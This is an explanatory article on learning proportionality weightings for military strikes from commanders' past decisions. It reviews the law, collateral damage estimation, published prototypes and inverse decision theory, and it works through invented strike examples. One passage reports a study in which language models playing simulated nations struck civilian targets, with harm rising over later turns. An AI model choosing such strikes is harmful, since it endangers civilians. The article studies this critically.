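# Learning proportionality weightings from commanders' past targeting decisions

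## The proportionality rule and the missing rate of exchange

Learning proportionality weightings from commanders' past targeting decisions is a proposal to put numbers on a rule in the law of war. The proportionality rule forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule does not specify how much advantage justifies how much harm. Armed forces still make that judgment every day, and the better-equipped ones keep files on the strikes they consider. The proposal is to fit a statistical model to those files to estimate the rate at which commanders trade military advantage against civilian harm. A planner could then consult the rate, or a machine could apply it.

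Learning a rate of exchange from commanders' past decisions works only if four things are true. The decisions must contain enough information to infer a rate, and the surviving records must be good enough to learn from. The decisions must also match what the law required. Finally, a rate learned from one war must still be right in the next.

### The text of the rule

The proportionality rule is set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b), as published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, prohibits attacks that may be expected to kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch one that would break this rule, and the attacker must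 cancel or suspend an attack if the excess becomes apparent later. Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, so a strike can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful because a smaller bomb would have been enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the proportionality rule as customary law too, which extends it to states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

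The weighing begins only once the target is a lawful one. A deliberate attack on civilians is illegal whatever it might gain.

Civilian harm can be extensive without being "excessive", according to *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a 2025 essay from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit could justify a good deal of civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify no civilian deaths. An attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians is not unlawful merely because more civilians than combatants died.

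The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime in international armed conflicts, but its test is harder to meet than the Protocol's. The harm must be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage, and the attacker must have known that the harm would follow. A strike can therefore violate the Protocol without being a war crime under the Statute, so the absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that a set of strikes was lawful.

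### The reasonable military commander

Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, judged by the information that the commander had, or could reasonably have had, before the attack. A strike may have been lawful even if it killed forty people whom nobody had reason to expect there, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody. The Lieber Institute notes that the outcome matters only as evidence of what the attackers believed or should have believed. Learning from past strikes therefore requires the estimates the commander had at the time, which a later casualty count cannot replace.

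The standard for the judgment is what a reasonable military commander would have decided, meaning a competent commander acting in good faith on the information available. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, the ICTY, proposed this test in 2000 when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It also doubted that commanders from different national traditions would always agree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate.

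Experts disagree about how objective the test is. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a 2016 meeting in Quebec where about twenty military, government and academic experts argued over it. One said the standard is inherently subjective, even when the commander is honest. Another replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation, and that nobody trains commanders to make one. Several thought that commanders can weigh the same case differently and all be reasonable, because they share a sense of the outer limit. If so, the law allows a limited range of decisions, and two commanders can disagree about a strike without either breaking the rule.

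### Three steps in one judgment

Zając (2023), a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, divides the proportionality judgment into estimating collateral damage, assessing the anticipated military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people can carry out these steps, and some are much easier to calculate than others.

The collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before an attack, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Zając describes the software for it as doing "physics, not ethics", because it mostly predicts what an explosion does to its surroundings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an American instruction since replaced by a newer one, has five levels of analysis. At each level the analyst takes the distance at which the weapon could do unacceptable harm, draws that distance around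 the target, and checks whether any civilian building or other protected object falls inside. If none does, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, which has finer analysis and tighter restrictions on the weapon. At the fourth level, for instance, the warhead must explode below ground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.

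Through the first three levels of this scheme, the acceptable risk is a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. That threshold is a value judgment, which planners make in advance and apply uniformly. The casualty analysis comes only at the fifth level and uses population density tables and casualty factors for each class of weapon. A strike that clears an earlier level can therefore go ahead with its risk recorded as "low" and no estimate of expected deaths.

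The calculation also has gaps. The American method leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and people walking or driving past. It does not apply to tank guns and other direct-fire weapons. Lawyers also disagree over how far to count indirect harm, such as the deaths that follow when a strike on a bridge also cuts the power to a city. So the estimate can largely be computed, but more computation cannot remove its margin of error. The French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) calls the method a "decision-support tool". The experts in Quebec likewise said that commanders know the estimate is only an input to a proportionality assessment.

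Anticipated military advantage is the concrete and direct military gain expected from an attack at the moment of decision, and it is hard to treat this way. Zając gives the example of a single tank. Destroying it may hardly matter unless it blocks the road the commander has chosen for a major offensive. The Quebec experts made much the same point about killing the leader of an armed group. The value depends on how easily the group could replace him, how much his death would disrupt its operations, and whether the attacker could exploit the disruption. Staff officers can and do debate such questions sensibly, but they have no table in which to look up the answers.

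Even if both assessments were perfect, judging whether the harm was excessive would require comparing, say, four civilian deaths with a two-week delay to an enemy offensive, which have no common unit. The ICTY committee called such things "unlike quantities and values" and listed their relative values among the questions that the law leaves unresolved. Zając doubts that exact answers exist even where everything at stake is civilian. Someone who thought it acceptable to make seven families homeless to save one life, but not eight, would strike most people as unhinged, and answers that differ by a factor of ten can both be plausible.

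Even a common unit would not be enough. One of the Quebec experts raised the case of an attack meant to foil an enemy attack on civilians. Both the harm and the advantage are then counted in civilian lives, but how many deaths the attacker may cause to prevent a given number remains an open question.

Military manuals help only at the extremes. An army may not bomb a refugee camp on the grounds that the refugees knit socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing the next field. The experts in Quebec also considered a strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and around fifteen civilians. The expert who presented the case saw no straightforward answer. Some armed forces use a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high, or gives them numerical scores, and immediately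 treats combinations such as high harm for low advantage as excessive. This speeds up the easy cases, but Zając objects that in hard cases it replaces an argument about what counts as "excessive" with one about what counts as "moderate" and "substantial".

The law does not specify a weighting, which is the amount of military advantage required to justify each unit of expected civilian harm. The higher a commander's weighting, the more advantage they require before accepting one expected civilian death.

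### One strike through the targeting cycle

Armed forces make the proportionality judgment as part of a planning routine. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the joint targeting cycle as six phases that need not run in strict order: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

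In an invented case, a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a city. Intelligence analysts find a workshop where the enemy assembles the rockets, close to a block of flats. They check that the workshop is a military objective, nominate it as a target and state what destroying it would achieve. Weapons specialists match a munition to the building, and a trained analyst produces the collateral damage estimate. The flats fall inside the hazard area at every level of the estimate, so the analyst has to forecast casualties, and the forecast is six civilian deaths. (The training syllabus of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a casualty estimation worksheet in its course materials.)

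The planners then look for ways to lower that number. At night the street is empty and the forecast drops to two, but fewer of the enemy's technicians are at work, so the advantage drops as well. Precautions often change both sides of the comparison, and the strike presented to the commander may differ a good deal from the one the analysts first proposed.

A legal adviser gives an opinion, and the commander who holds authority for strikes of this kind approves or refuses. The order of events varies. The Quebec experts described an American process that considers proportionality last, after all feasible precautions, and a European one that considers it early and returns to it repeatedly. Some of them worried that the American order might lead a commander to conclude that a strike is proportionate merely because the staff has taken every precaution. Even after approval, a pilot who arrives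 to find a crowd outside the workshop has to reassess. After the strike, the staff compares the result with the forecast, and a pattern of error ought to change the next estimate.

The experts reported that technologically advanced militaries usually document these assessments and decisions. The decision record is the stored file on a proposed strike, containing the estimates, the advice given, and the approval or refusal. Planned strikes probably leave the most complete files. When a target appears suddenly, the staff makes the same assessment with less time and intelligence, and troops under fire often lack both the information and the opportunity to make one. Even the most complete file may not contain a weighting, because the commander can complete every step without stating one.

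### Casualty cut-off values

The procedure includes a casualty cut-off value, which can be mistaken for a weighting. It is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. If the value for the workshop strike were five, the daytime version, with six expected deaths, would need approval from a higher headquarters, while the local commander could decide on the night version, with two.

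Neither fact determines whether the strike is lawful. Two deaths could be excessive if the enemy were about to abandon the workshop anyway, and six might be acceptable if its rockets were about to hit a crowded city. The legal limit depends on the military advantage, but the cut-off stays fixed until the headquarters changes it. Some of the Quebec experts considered such orders stricter than the law, since even a plainly proportionate strike must be referred to a senior officer once the forecast reaches the cut-off. They thought referral was useful because the senior officer has more information and more staff, and has not spent weeks tracking the target.

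Dorsey is more worried about strikes that fall below the cut-off. She objects that a fixed number invites commanders to treat it as an allowance and rubber-stamp a calculation, when the law requires a judgment on each case. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, speaking to Defense Daily, defended the cut-off values, arguing that they force a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. Both may be right, since different headquarters may use the values differently. But the cut-off determines who makes the decision, so a model trained on decision records that mistook it for a proportionality weighting would learn an administrative rule.

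### Learning from decisions

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the choices a person made in recorded situations. Such a model could use the file on the workshop to predict whether the commander approved the strike, without needing an explanation of the decision.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the goals or weights that would explain a person's behaviour. Applied to a long run of such files, it would search for the weighting that best explains the commander's approvals and refusals.

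## The case for learning from commanders, and what has been built

The four conditions for learning a weighting from commanders' decisions form the premises of an argument:

1. A commander's approvals and refusals contain enough information to recover a weighting.
2. Armed forces hold records good enough to recover it from.
3. The decisions of experienced commanders are the best evidence of what the proportionality rule requires.
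4. A weighting learned from past strikes carries over to new situations.

If all four hold, a model fitted to the records would give planners a weighting with some legal authority. Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, though lawyers and computer scientists have defended parts of it, mostly while arguing for something else.

### Deeks's proposal

*Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) offers a general plan for training military algorithms with the law in mind. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, accepts that translating abstract legal concepts directly into code is very hard, so she would have lawyers work both before and after the algorithm. Her 2022 summary for the Lieber Institute, also titled *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, sets out three phases.

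Lawyers and programmers first identify the legal rules relevant to a type of operation and the facts that matter most under those rules. Programmers then build those facts into the algorithm and train it on "past cases" that contain them. They can limit the system's scope and have it display only high-confidence recommendations. Finally, the algorithm returns a prediction with a confidence level, and a military lawyer decides whether the legal test is met and advises the commander.

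In her worked example, an algorithm predicts whether a person poses an imperative threat to security and should be detained, using facts such as hostile acts, age, earlier detentions, tribal relationships and communications. She compares this with the algorithms that judges consult on bail and parole. The summary lists proportionality among several things that militaries may want to predict, but does not describe what a past case of proportionality would contain.

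The gap matters because a prediction that someone is dangerous can, at least sometimes, be checked against a ground truth, meaning an independent correct answer. If the person goes free, observers can see whether they attack somebody. A judgment that four civilian deaths were excessive can't be checked this way, because no later event shows whether it was right.

Deeks expects other benefits from building such a model. Officials would have to agree in advance on which factors count, departments other than Defense might get a say, and armed forces could audit their decisions more easily. Officers might also have to explain more clearly what drives the judgments they now make without a computer. Most of these benefits would follow even if the trained model proved useless.

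### Support for each premise

An explicit proposal to train on approved and refused strikes is hard to find. The nearest is a single sentence in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), which designs a targeting system that would apply the law of war. The paper imagines the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel. A commander who bombs the hotel can state the expected advantage and the expected harm, and can argue that the harm was not excessive, but probably cannot say how much weight they gave each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured. The paper suggests that, with a good framework of relevant factors, someone might discover the weights inductively from many different cases.

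Premise 1 rests on the idea that people can trade one thing against another fairly consistently without being able to state the rate. Their choices reveal the rate only if the cases vary enough and include refusals. An officer who approved every strike on the list would show only that their limit lay beyond the worst one. The officer must also have based the decisions on harm and advantage, not on something else in the file.

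Hardly anyone argues that the records are adequate. Deeks warns that training needs a lot of high-quality data and leaves open where it would come from. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers point out in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that armed forces record the results of attacks for after-action reviews even when they plan no further attacks. Those results are of some use, but they cannot replace the commander's forecasts, and a refused strike leaves no results to review.

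The claim that commanders' decisions are the best evidence of the law rests on the legal test. If the test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided, then competent commanders' decisions look like examples of the test being applied. But reasonable commanders can disagree about the same strike, as Zurek and colleagues accept in the hotel case, so an approval is evidence only that a trade was tolerable, not of what the law requires. Zając adds that commanders can be plainly wrong about military advantage, for instance by overvaluing a useless position or an outdated enemy weapon. The premise therefore needs some way to identify the sound decisions, and it is not obvious that a vote among experts would identify them.

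Zurek and colleagues build their system on "values", which they define as concepts that hold across situations. But they also describe the preferences of real decision-makers as individual and circumstantial, shaped by culture and religion. Both can be true if every commander cares about civilians and military gain but the rate at which they trade one for the other varies. Premise 4 requires that rate to stay the same in new situations. Deeks's advice to retest machine learning systems frequently suggests that she would not assume it does.

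### A model with a blank in it

No published system appears to have learned a proportionality weighting from real approvals and refusals. Existing prototypes either leave the weighting blank or take it from a rule someone wrote.

One study, *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023), does use real strike decisions, but to improve a security score rather than to learn from commanders. Its data come from the American air war in Vietnam in the last quarter of 1969, when US Air Force commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions. An American evaluation system gave each region a security score, built from twenty component scores. The researchers look for a better way to combine the components, and they judge the alternatives by how security, the economy and civic life fared in surveys from January 1970. They average over the commanders' decisions about where to bomb,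 treating them as a step between the score and these outcomes. If they were learning from the commanders, they would try to reproduce those decisions.

The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a Dutch prototype, a "computational weighting model" by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers. The model is for systems that support military decisions, and it compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage. The working paper also considers whether a commander could explain the model's output and how the model fits the reasonable commander standard.

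Kwik and colleagues, an overlapping group, give a simple form of the comparison. For each possible attack, the system divides the expected incidental harm (IH) by the military advantage (MA). The attack is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

and illegal otherwise. The number p is the most harm that one unit of advantage can justify, so the weighting is 1/p.

Suppose the night strike on the rocket workshop, with its two expected civilian deaths, would bring 10 units of advantage on some agreed scale. The ratio of deaths to advantage is 0.2. If p is 0.25, each death requires 4 units of advantage and the strike passes. If p is 0.1, each death requires 10 units and it fails. The result depends on p, and the paper gives no value for it.

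The 2023 version has more moving parts. It breaks military advantage into smaller values, such as ground gained and disruption to the enemy, and gives each a score. A formula can produce the scores, or human annotators can rate a set of possible outcomes and a statistical model can learn to predict their ratings. This is learning from human judgment, but it teaches the system how useful or harmful an outcome is, and p is still missing. (The 2023 paper also replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, and as printed its proportionality test points the wrong way: with that score held fixed, a strike can fail for promising too much advantage.)

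Zurek and colleagues think the main difficulty is scoring the outcomes, and that balancing them is comparatively easy. That is true only once somebody has supplied p, because the balancing formula is incomplete without it.

Their design would allow opaque machine learning in some parts of the system, such as classifying situations, but would keep the legal tests as explicit rules, because a commander has to be able to justify an attack afterwards. Anyone learning a weighting might want to copy this, since a lawyer could then read the learned p and object to it.

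### Maathuis's models

Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, has implemented several models. Her 2026 paper, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, describes a strike by four features. Civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives 54 possible combinations.

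At each step of training, the program draws one of the 54 cases at random and answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It gains 10 points if the answer matches an expert rule and loses 10 otherwise. It learns by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each answer to each case and gradually favours the answer with the higher estimate. After 1,000 rounds, the program's answers matched the rule in all 54 cases, of which 34 were proportional and 20 disproportional.

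The 100 per cent accuracy measures agreement with the rule that the program trained on. A test of learning usually holds some cases back, but here there are only 54 possible cases, and both training and testing use all of them. A lookup table with 54 rows would have scored as well. The task is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, which is useful when an action changes what happens next. Here each new case is drawn at random, regardless of the program's earlier answers.

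In a second version, Maathuis counts psychological harm as part of civilian injury. The number of disproportional cases rises from 20 to 22, and the program again matches all 54. The extra two come from a change in the expert rule, which the program reproduced. Any weighting in these models comes from the person who wrote the rule. It is also too coarse to show how much military advantage one expected death requires, because "high" civilian deaths might mean eight or eighty.

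Maathuis tried two other training methods on the same 54 cases in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the answer it actually gives next, rather than the best answer available. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each answer, in steps of limited size. Maathuis and Scharringa's earlier model, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, which allows a level of harm to be partly "medium" and partly "high". Training adjusts where the labels overlap. One of the model's rules classifies a strike as highly disproportional if injury is low, deaths are high, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low.

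| Method | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-fuzzy (2025) | 72% | 64% |
| Q-learning (2026) | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA (2026) | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO (2026) | 100% | 100% |

Maathuis attributes SARSA's 44 per cent accuracy to bias in the updates and too little exploration, but the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A program with that accuracy, gaining 10 points for each right answer and losing 10 for each wrong one, would lose points on average, yet its total reward settled at about +48 per round. If the expert rule was the same as in the Q-learning paper, a program that always answered "proportional" would also have been right 63 per cent of the time. The most likely explanation is a fault in the training or scoring, so the low accuracy is poor evidence that proportionality is hard to learn.

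The neuro-fuzzy scores are below 100 per cent, but they too measure how well a model reproduces labels that follow from a taxonomy and a set of rules. None of these papers reports a comparison with commanders' decisions.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate something closer to a planning cell. A human operator and an AI assistant spend an hour assessing a cyber-attack on a coastal city's air-defence network that could also cut hospital data links. Maathuis and Cools assume the starting values, such as 0.50 for the human's expertise and 0.40 for the AI's competence. The proportionality score stays slightly positive for half an hour. Then trust in the AI collapses, the human withdraws the AI's authority, and the military advantage turns negative. The advantage changes because the simulation makes it depend partly on the AI's authority,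 although under the proportionality rule it should depend on what the attack would do to the enemy.

### Rules, records or general text

Someone could fill in p by asking experts to write it down, inferring it from recorded decisions, or accepting whatever a language model learned from general training text.

Some experts have named a rate for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. Zając applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded soldiers. The captain tried other ways to clear a building, then fired missiles into it knowing that a mother and child were inside. Hurka's rate allows the strike if the two soldiers would otherwise have died, but it would not if two mothers and four children had been in the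 building. The rate is an ethical claim and is of limited use, because commanders can seldom estimate how many lives a strike will save.

Zając suggests giving autonomous weapons a set of "price tags" that people would fix in advance, stating how much collateral damage the destruction of each type of military hardware can justify. He limits this to conventional wars of attrition, where it is fairly plausible. Tank crews and platoon leaders rarely know how one shot will affect the campaign. They reason instead that the enemy is losing tanks faster than they are, or that an $80,000 missile is a fair price for a tank worth several million. A table of values would omit little that these soldiers consider, but much that higher headquarters does, such as which road a tank is blocking.

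Written rules at least have an author people can argue with, but nobody chose a language model's weighting. Any tendency the model has to trade military advantage against civilian lives is a by-product of learning from an enormous mixture of text.

Asking such a model about the law does not reveal the tendency. A sample question from *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military rules, describes a target with "significant" military advantage and 15 likely civilian casualties, and asks what mainly constrains the attack. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions, so a model can answer correctly without indicating whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

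*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choose in simulated crises. Newer models have since overtaken all three. In each simulation, a single model played six fictional nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included 15 kinds of strike, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

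Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real incidents in a database of armed conflict. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential city as 221. He borrowed the unit from the US military's casualty cut-off value, which was reportedly 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

All three models struck purely civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. Dual-use strikes were far more common, at between 15 and 17 per simulation, and did not differ reliably between models. Across all models, the average expected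 deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The harm the models accepted varied little by region.

These results show that the choice of model matters and that long simulations drift towards more harmful strikes. They don't provide a proportionality weighting, because Drinkall scored harm but not military advantage. The harm score also mixes proportionality with the separate question of whether a target may be attacked at all, which already rules out a deliberate attack on a refugee camp. The models chose dual-use targets about equally often, so much of the gap between LLaMA-3.1's average of 28.4 expected deaths per strike and Gemini-2.5's 17.6 probably comes from LLaMA-3.1's extra attacks on civilians. Drinkall cautions that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and he offers the scores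 only for comparing models.

Recorded decisions would have advantages over either alternative. The officers who made them knew things about the target that no author of a rule could have anticipated, and they had to answer for the result. If their decisions reflect a stable rate, it comes from the people the law uses as its standard, and it could supply the value that Kwik and colleagues left open. But the files don't record p, and estimating it from many of them requires a statistical model of how the commander chose.

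## How a weighting is inferred from approvals and refusals

Imagine that a commander's files are perfect. They cover every strike the commander considered, with the estimates exactly as they stood at the time and a clear approval or refusal at the end. Let C be the expected civilian deaths from the collateral damage estimate, and let M be a score for the anticipated military advantage on some agreed scale. The commander has a weighting, w, and approves a strike whenever

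M ≥ wC

This is the test that Kwik, Zurek and van Engers wrote for their targeting system, rearranged so that w stands for 1/p. The task is to infer w from the M, C and decision recorded in the files.

### Four invented cases

Here are four invented strikes by one commander.

| Target | M | C | M/C | Decision | What follows for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 6 | 2 | 3 | Approved | at most 3 |
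| Bridge | 8 | 4 | 2 | Approved | at most 2 |
| Command post | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | Refused | above 1.2 |
| Mortar team | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Refused | above 1.5 |

Since the commander approved the depot, 6 must be at least 2w, so w is at most 3. The approval of the bridge lowers that upper limit to 2. Since the commander refused the command post, 6 must be less than 5w, so w is above 1.2. The refusal of the mortar team raises that lower limit to 1.5. Together, the four decisions put w above 1.5 and no higher than 2.

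The ratio M/C is the weighting at which a strike would only just pass. An approval therefore means that w is at or below that ratio, and a refusal means that it is above. Only the bridge and the mortar team determine the range for w, because one has the lowest ratio among the approvals and the other has the highest among the refusals.

More files narrow the range of possible weightings only if the decisions in them are also close. A warehouse strike with M = 7 and C = 4 has a ratio of 1.75, so approving or refusing it would halve the range. Approving a strike with M = 20 and C = 1 would show only that w is at most 20, and a thousand more approvals like it would add nothing. Approving a strike with no expected deaths gives no information about w, because such a strike passes at any weighting.

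The range of 1.5 to 2 leaves some cases undecided. For a strike expected to kill ten civilians, this commander would require somewhere between 15 and 20 units of advantage, so a planner couldn't tell whether the commander would approve a strike worth 17.

### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory is the general method for inferring a trade-off from separate yes-or-no choices. Davies and, separately, Swartz and colleagues introduced it for doctors deciding on treatment from a few test results. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions the method needs.

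The running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the weight given to treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the weight given to missing one. The doctor does best by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If c is 0.2, a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and the doctor treats at any probability of 20 per cent or more. An observer who knows the probabilities can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

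Hard decisions are therefore more informative than easy ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, however they weigh liberty against public health. People disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test, and their decisions reveal how they weigh the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right answer is always obvious, no number of decisions will reveal the trade-off.

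They also give a formula. To find the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c ε is the share of cases that fall within ε of the threshold on each side. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A strike has no ground truth comparable to the heart attack, so the threshold has to be on M/C instead of on a probability. The counting argument still applies because it requires only a single cut-off on a measurable quantity. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate w to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. If a tenth of the strikes have ratios within 0.1 above w and another tenth within 0.1 below, 37 decisions are enough. If only one in a hundred falls in each range, the analyst needs 369. A few dozen decisions that divided the staff could therefore help more in estimating w than ten thousand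 easy ones.

### Inconsistent commanders

People don't apply a threshold perfectly. Suppose the same commander also approved a strike on a tunnel with M = 7 and C = 5. That approval requires w to be at most 1.4, but the refusal to strike the mortar team requires it to be above 1.5, so no weighting fits all five decisions.

The usual repair is to make approval a matter of probability:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(M − wC)))

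This is the logistic model. M − wC is the strike's surplus, meaning the advantage left after subtracting w times the expected deaths. When the surplus is zero, the chance of approval is 50 per cent. The number b measures the commander's consistency. With b at 0, every strike has a 50 per cent chance of approval. If w is 1.75, the bridge has a surplus of 1, so its chance of approval is 73 per cent with b at 1 and 99 per cent with b at 5. As b grows, the model approaches the strict rule.

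Analysts fit w by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value, they calculate the probability that the model gives to the decision the commander actually made in each case, multiply these together, and keep the value with the largest product. For the original four cases, with b fixed at 1:

- At w = 1, the product is 0.07, because the model makes both refusals unlikely.
- At w = 1.72, the four probabilities are 0.93, 0.75, 0.93 and 0.61, and the product is 0.40, the highest possible.
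- At w = 3, the product is below 0.01, mostly because the approval of the bridge becomes very unlikely.

In practice b is unknown too, and the computer searches for both numbers at once. With the original four cases the search never finds a best answer, because no decision contradicts another and a larger b always fits better. At w = 1.75 the product rises from 0.40 to 0.92 as b goes from 1 to 5. As b grows without limit, every weighting strictly between 1.5 and 2 approaches a perfect fit, so the analyst is left with the same range as before.

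With the tunnel added, the search reaches an answer, with w about 1.36 and b about 2.4. This estimate of w is below the whole of the earlier range. The model measures a mistake by the size of the surplus or shortfall, and at 1.36 the only decision on the wrong side is the refusal of the mortar team, which had a surplus of about 0.3. Keeping w at 1.5 would make the tunnel a larger mistake, with a shortfall of 0.5. One decision can move the estimate this far because there are only five, whereas in a file of several hundred it would take a pattern of decisions.

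The formula doesn't identify the source of the inconsistency. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) distinguishes errors added to an otherwise optimal decision from errors in the parameters the decision-maker used. A commander might have a steady weighting and occasionally slip in applying it, or the weighting itself might shift from day to day. If it shifts, an analyst should report its spread, because a single best value would be misleading.

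Laidlaw and Russell raise a more serious objection to noise models like this one, which is that people can be wrong systematically and random noise cannot represent that. In their example, a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and so misjudges the same sort of patient every time. An observer who knows which facts the doctor used can still infer the trade-off from no more decisions than before. If the observer also has to infer which facts the doctor used, the number of decisions needed can quadruple each time the margin of error is halved. A commander who never reads the annex on the hospital next to a target would pose the same problem.

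### Copying the decision

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the model learns directly from pairs of situations and actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace it to the late 1980s and early self-driving systems such as ALVINN, which turned visual input directly into driving commands. They describe cloning as learning how an expert acts, and inverse reinforcement learning as learning why the expert acts that way.

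A clone trained on strike files could use everything in them, including the type of target, the time of day, the legal adviser's opinion and whether the forecast exceeded the casualty cut-off value. It might then predict approvals very well, but it would not produce a weighting. An analyst could measure how its predictions change as C rises, but the result would probably differ for each type of target.

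The logistic model also predicts approvals, so copying and inferring are more alike than their names suggest. They differ because the logistic model is restricted to M − wC. Expected deaths can affect its prediction only through w, so an analyst can read w off the fitted model. But anything else that influenced the commander also ends up in w or in the noise.

The two approaches differ on unfamiliar cases. If the files contain no strike with more than ten expected deaths, a clone has no comparable examples when a planner proposes one with fifty. The fitted weighting still sets a threshold, requiring at least 50w units of advantage. That threshold may be too low, because a commander who accepts two units per death for small numbers might well demand more per death when a strike would kill everyone on a street.

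The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the same contrast with driving. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to find which features of the route made the turn worthwhile.

### Learning from sequences

Inverse reinforcement learning was first developed for behaviour in which each action changes what can happen next. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, from behaviour they assumed to be optimal. They found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so they chose one that made the observed behaviour outscore the alternatives by as much as possible.

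Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to skills that people can demonstrate but not specify. They noted that they could both drive competently, but neither could confidently say how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed. Copying a recorded drive would fail because the traffic is different each time. So they treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm picks weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's advantage is negligible.

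They prove that the learner ends up doing nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, although the algorithm may never recover the true weights. Suppose a learner's strike campaign has the same total advantage and the same total expected deaths as the commander's. The two campaigns then score equally at any value of w, so the learner doesn't need to know w. The guarantee is enough for a robot that only has to drive well, but it doesn't help a planner who wants the weighting itself.

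Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) allowed for inconsistent decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each complete sequence of actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so higher-reward sequences are more likely but lower-reward ones remain possible. They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood. If the only options are to strike, with reward b(M − wC), or to do nothing, with reward zero, their formula reduces to the logistic model above.

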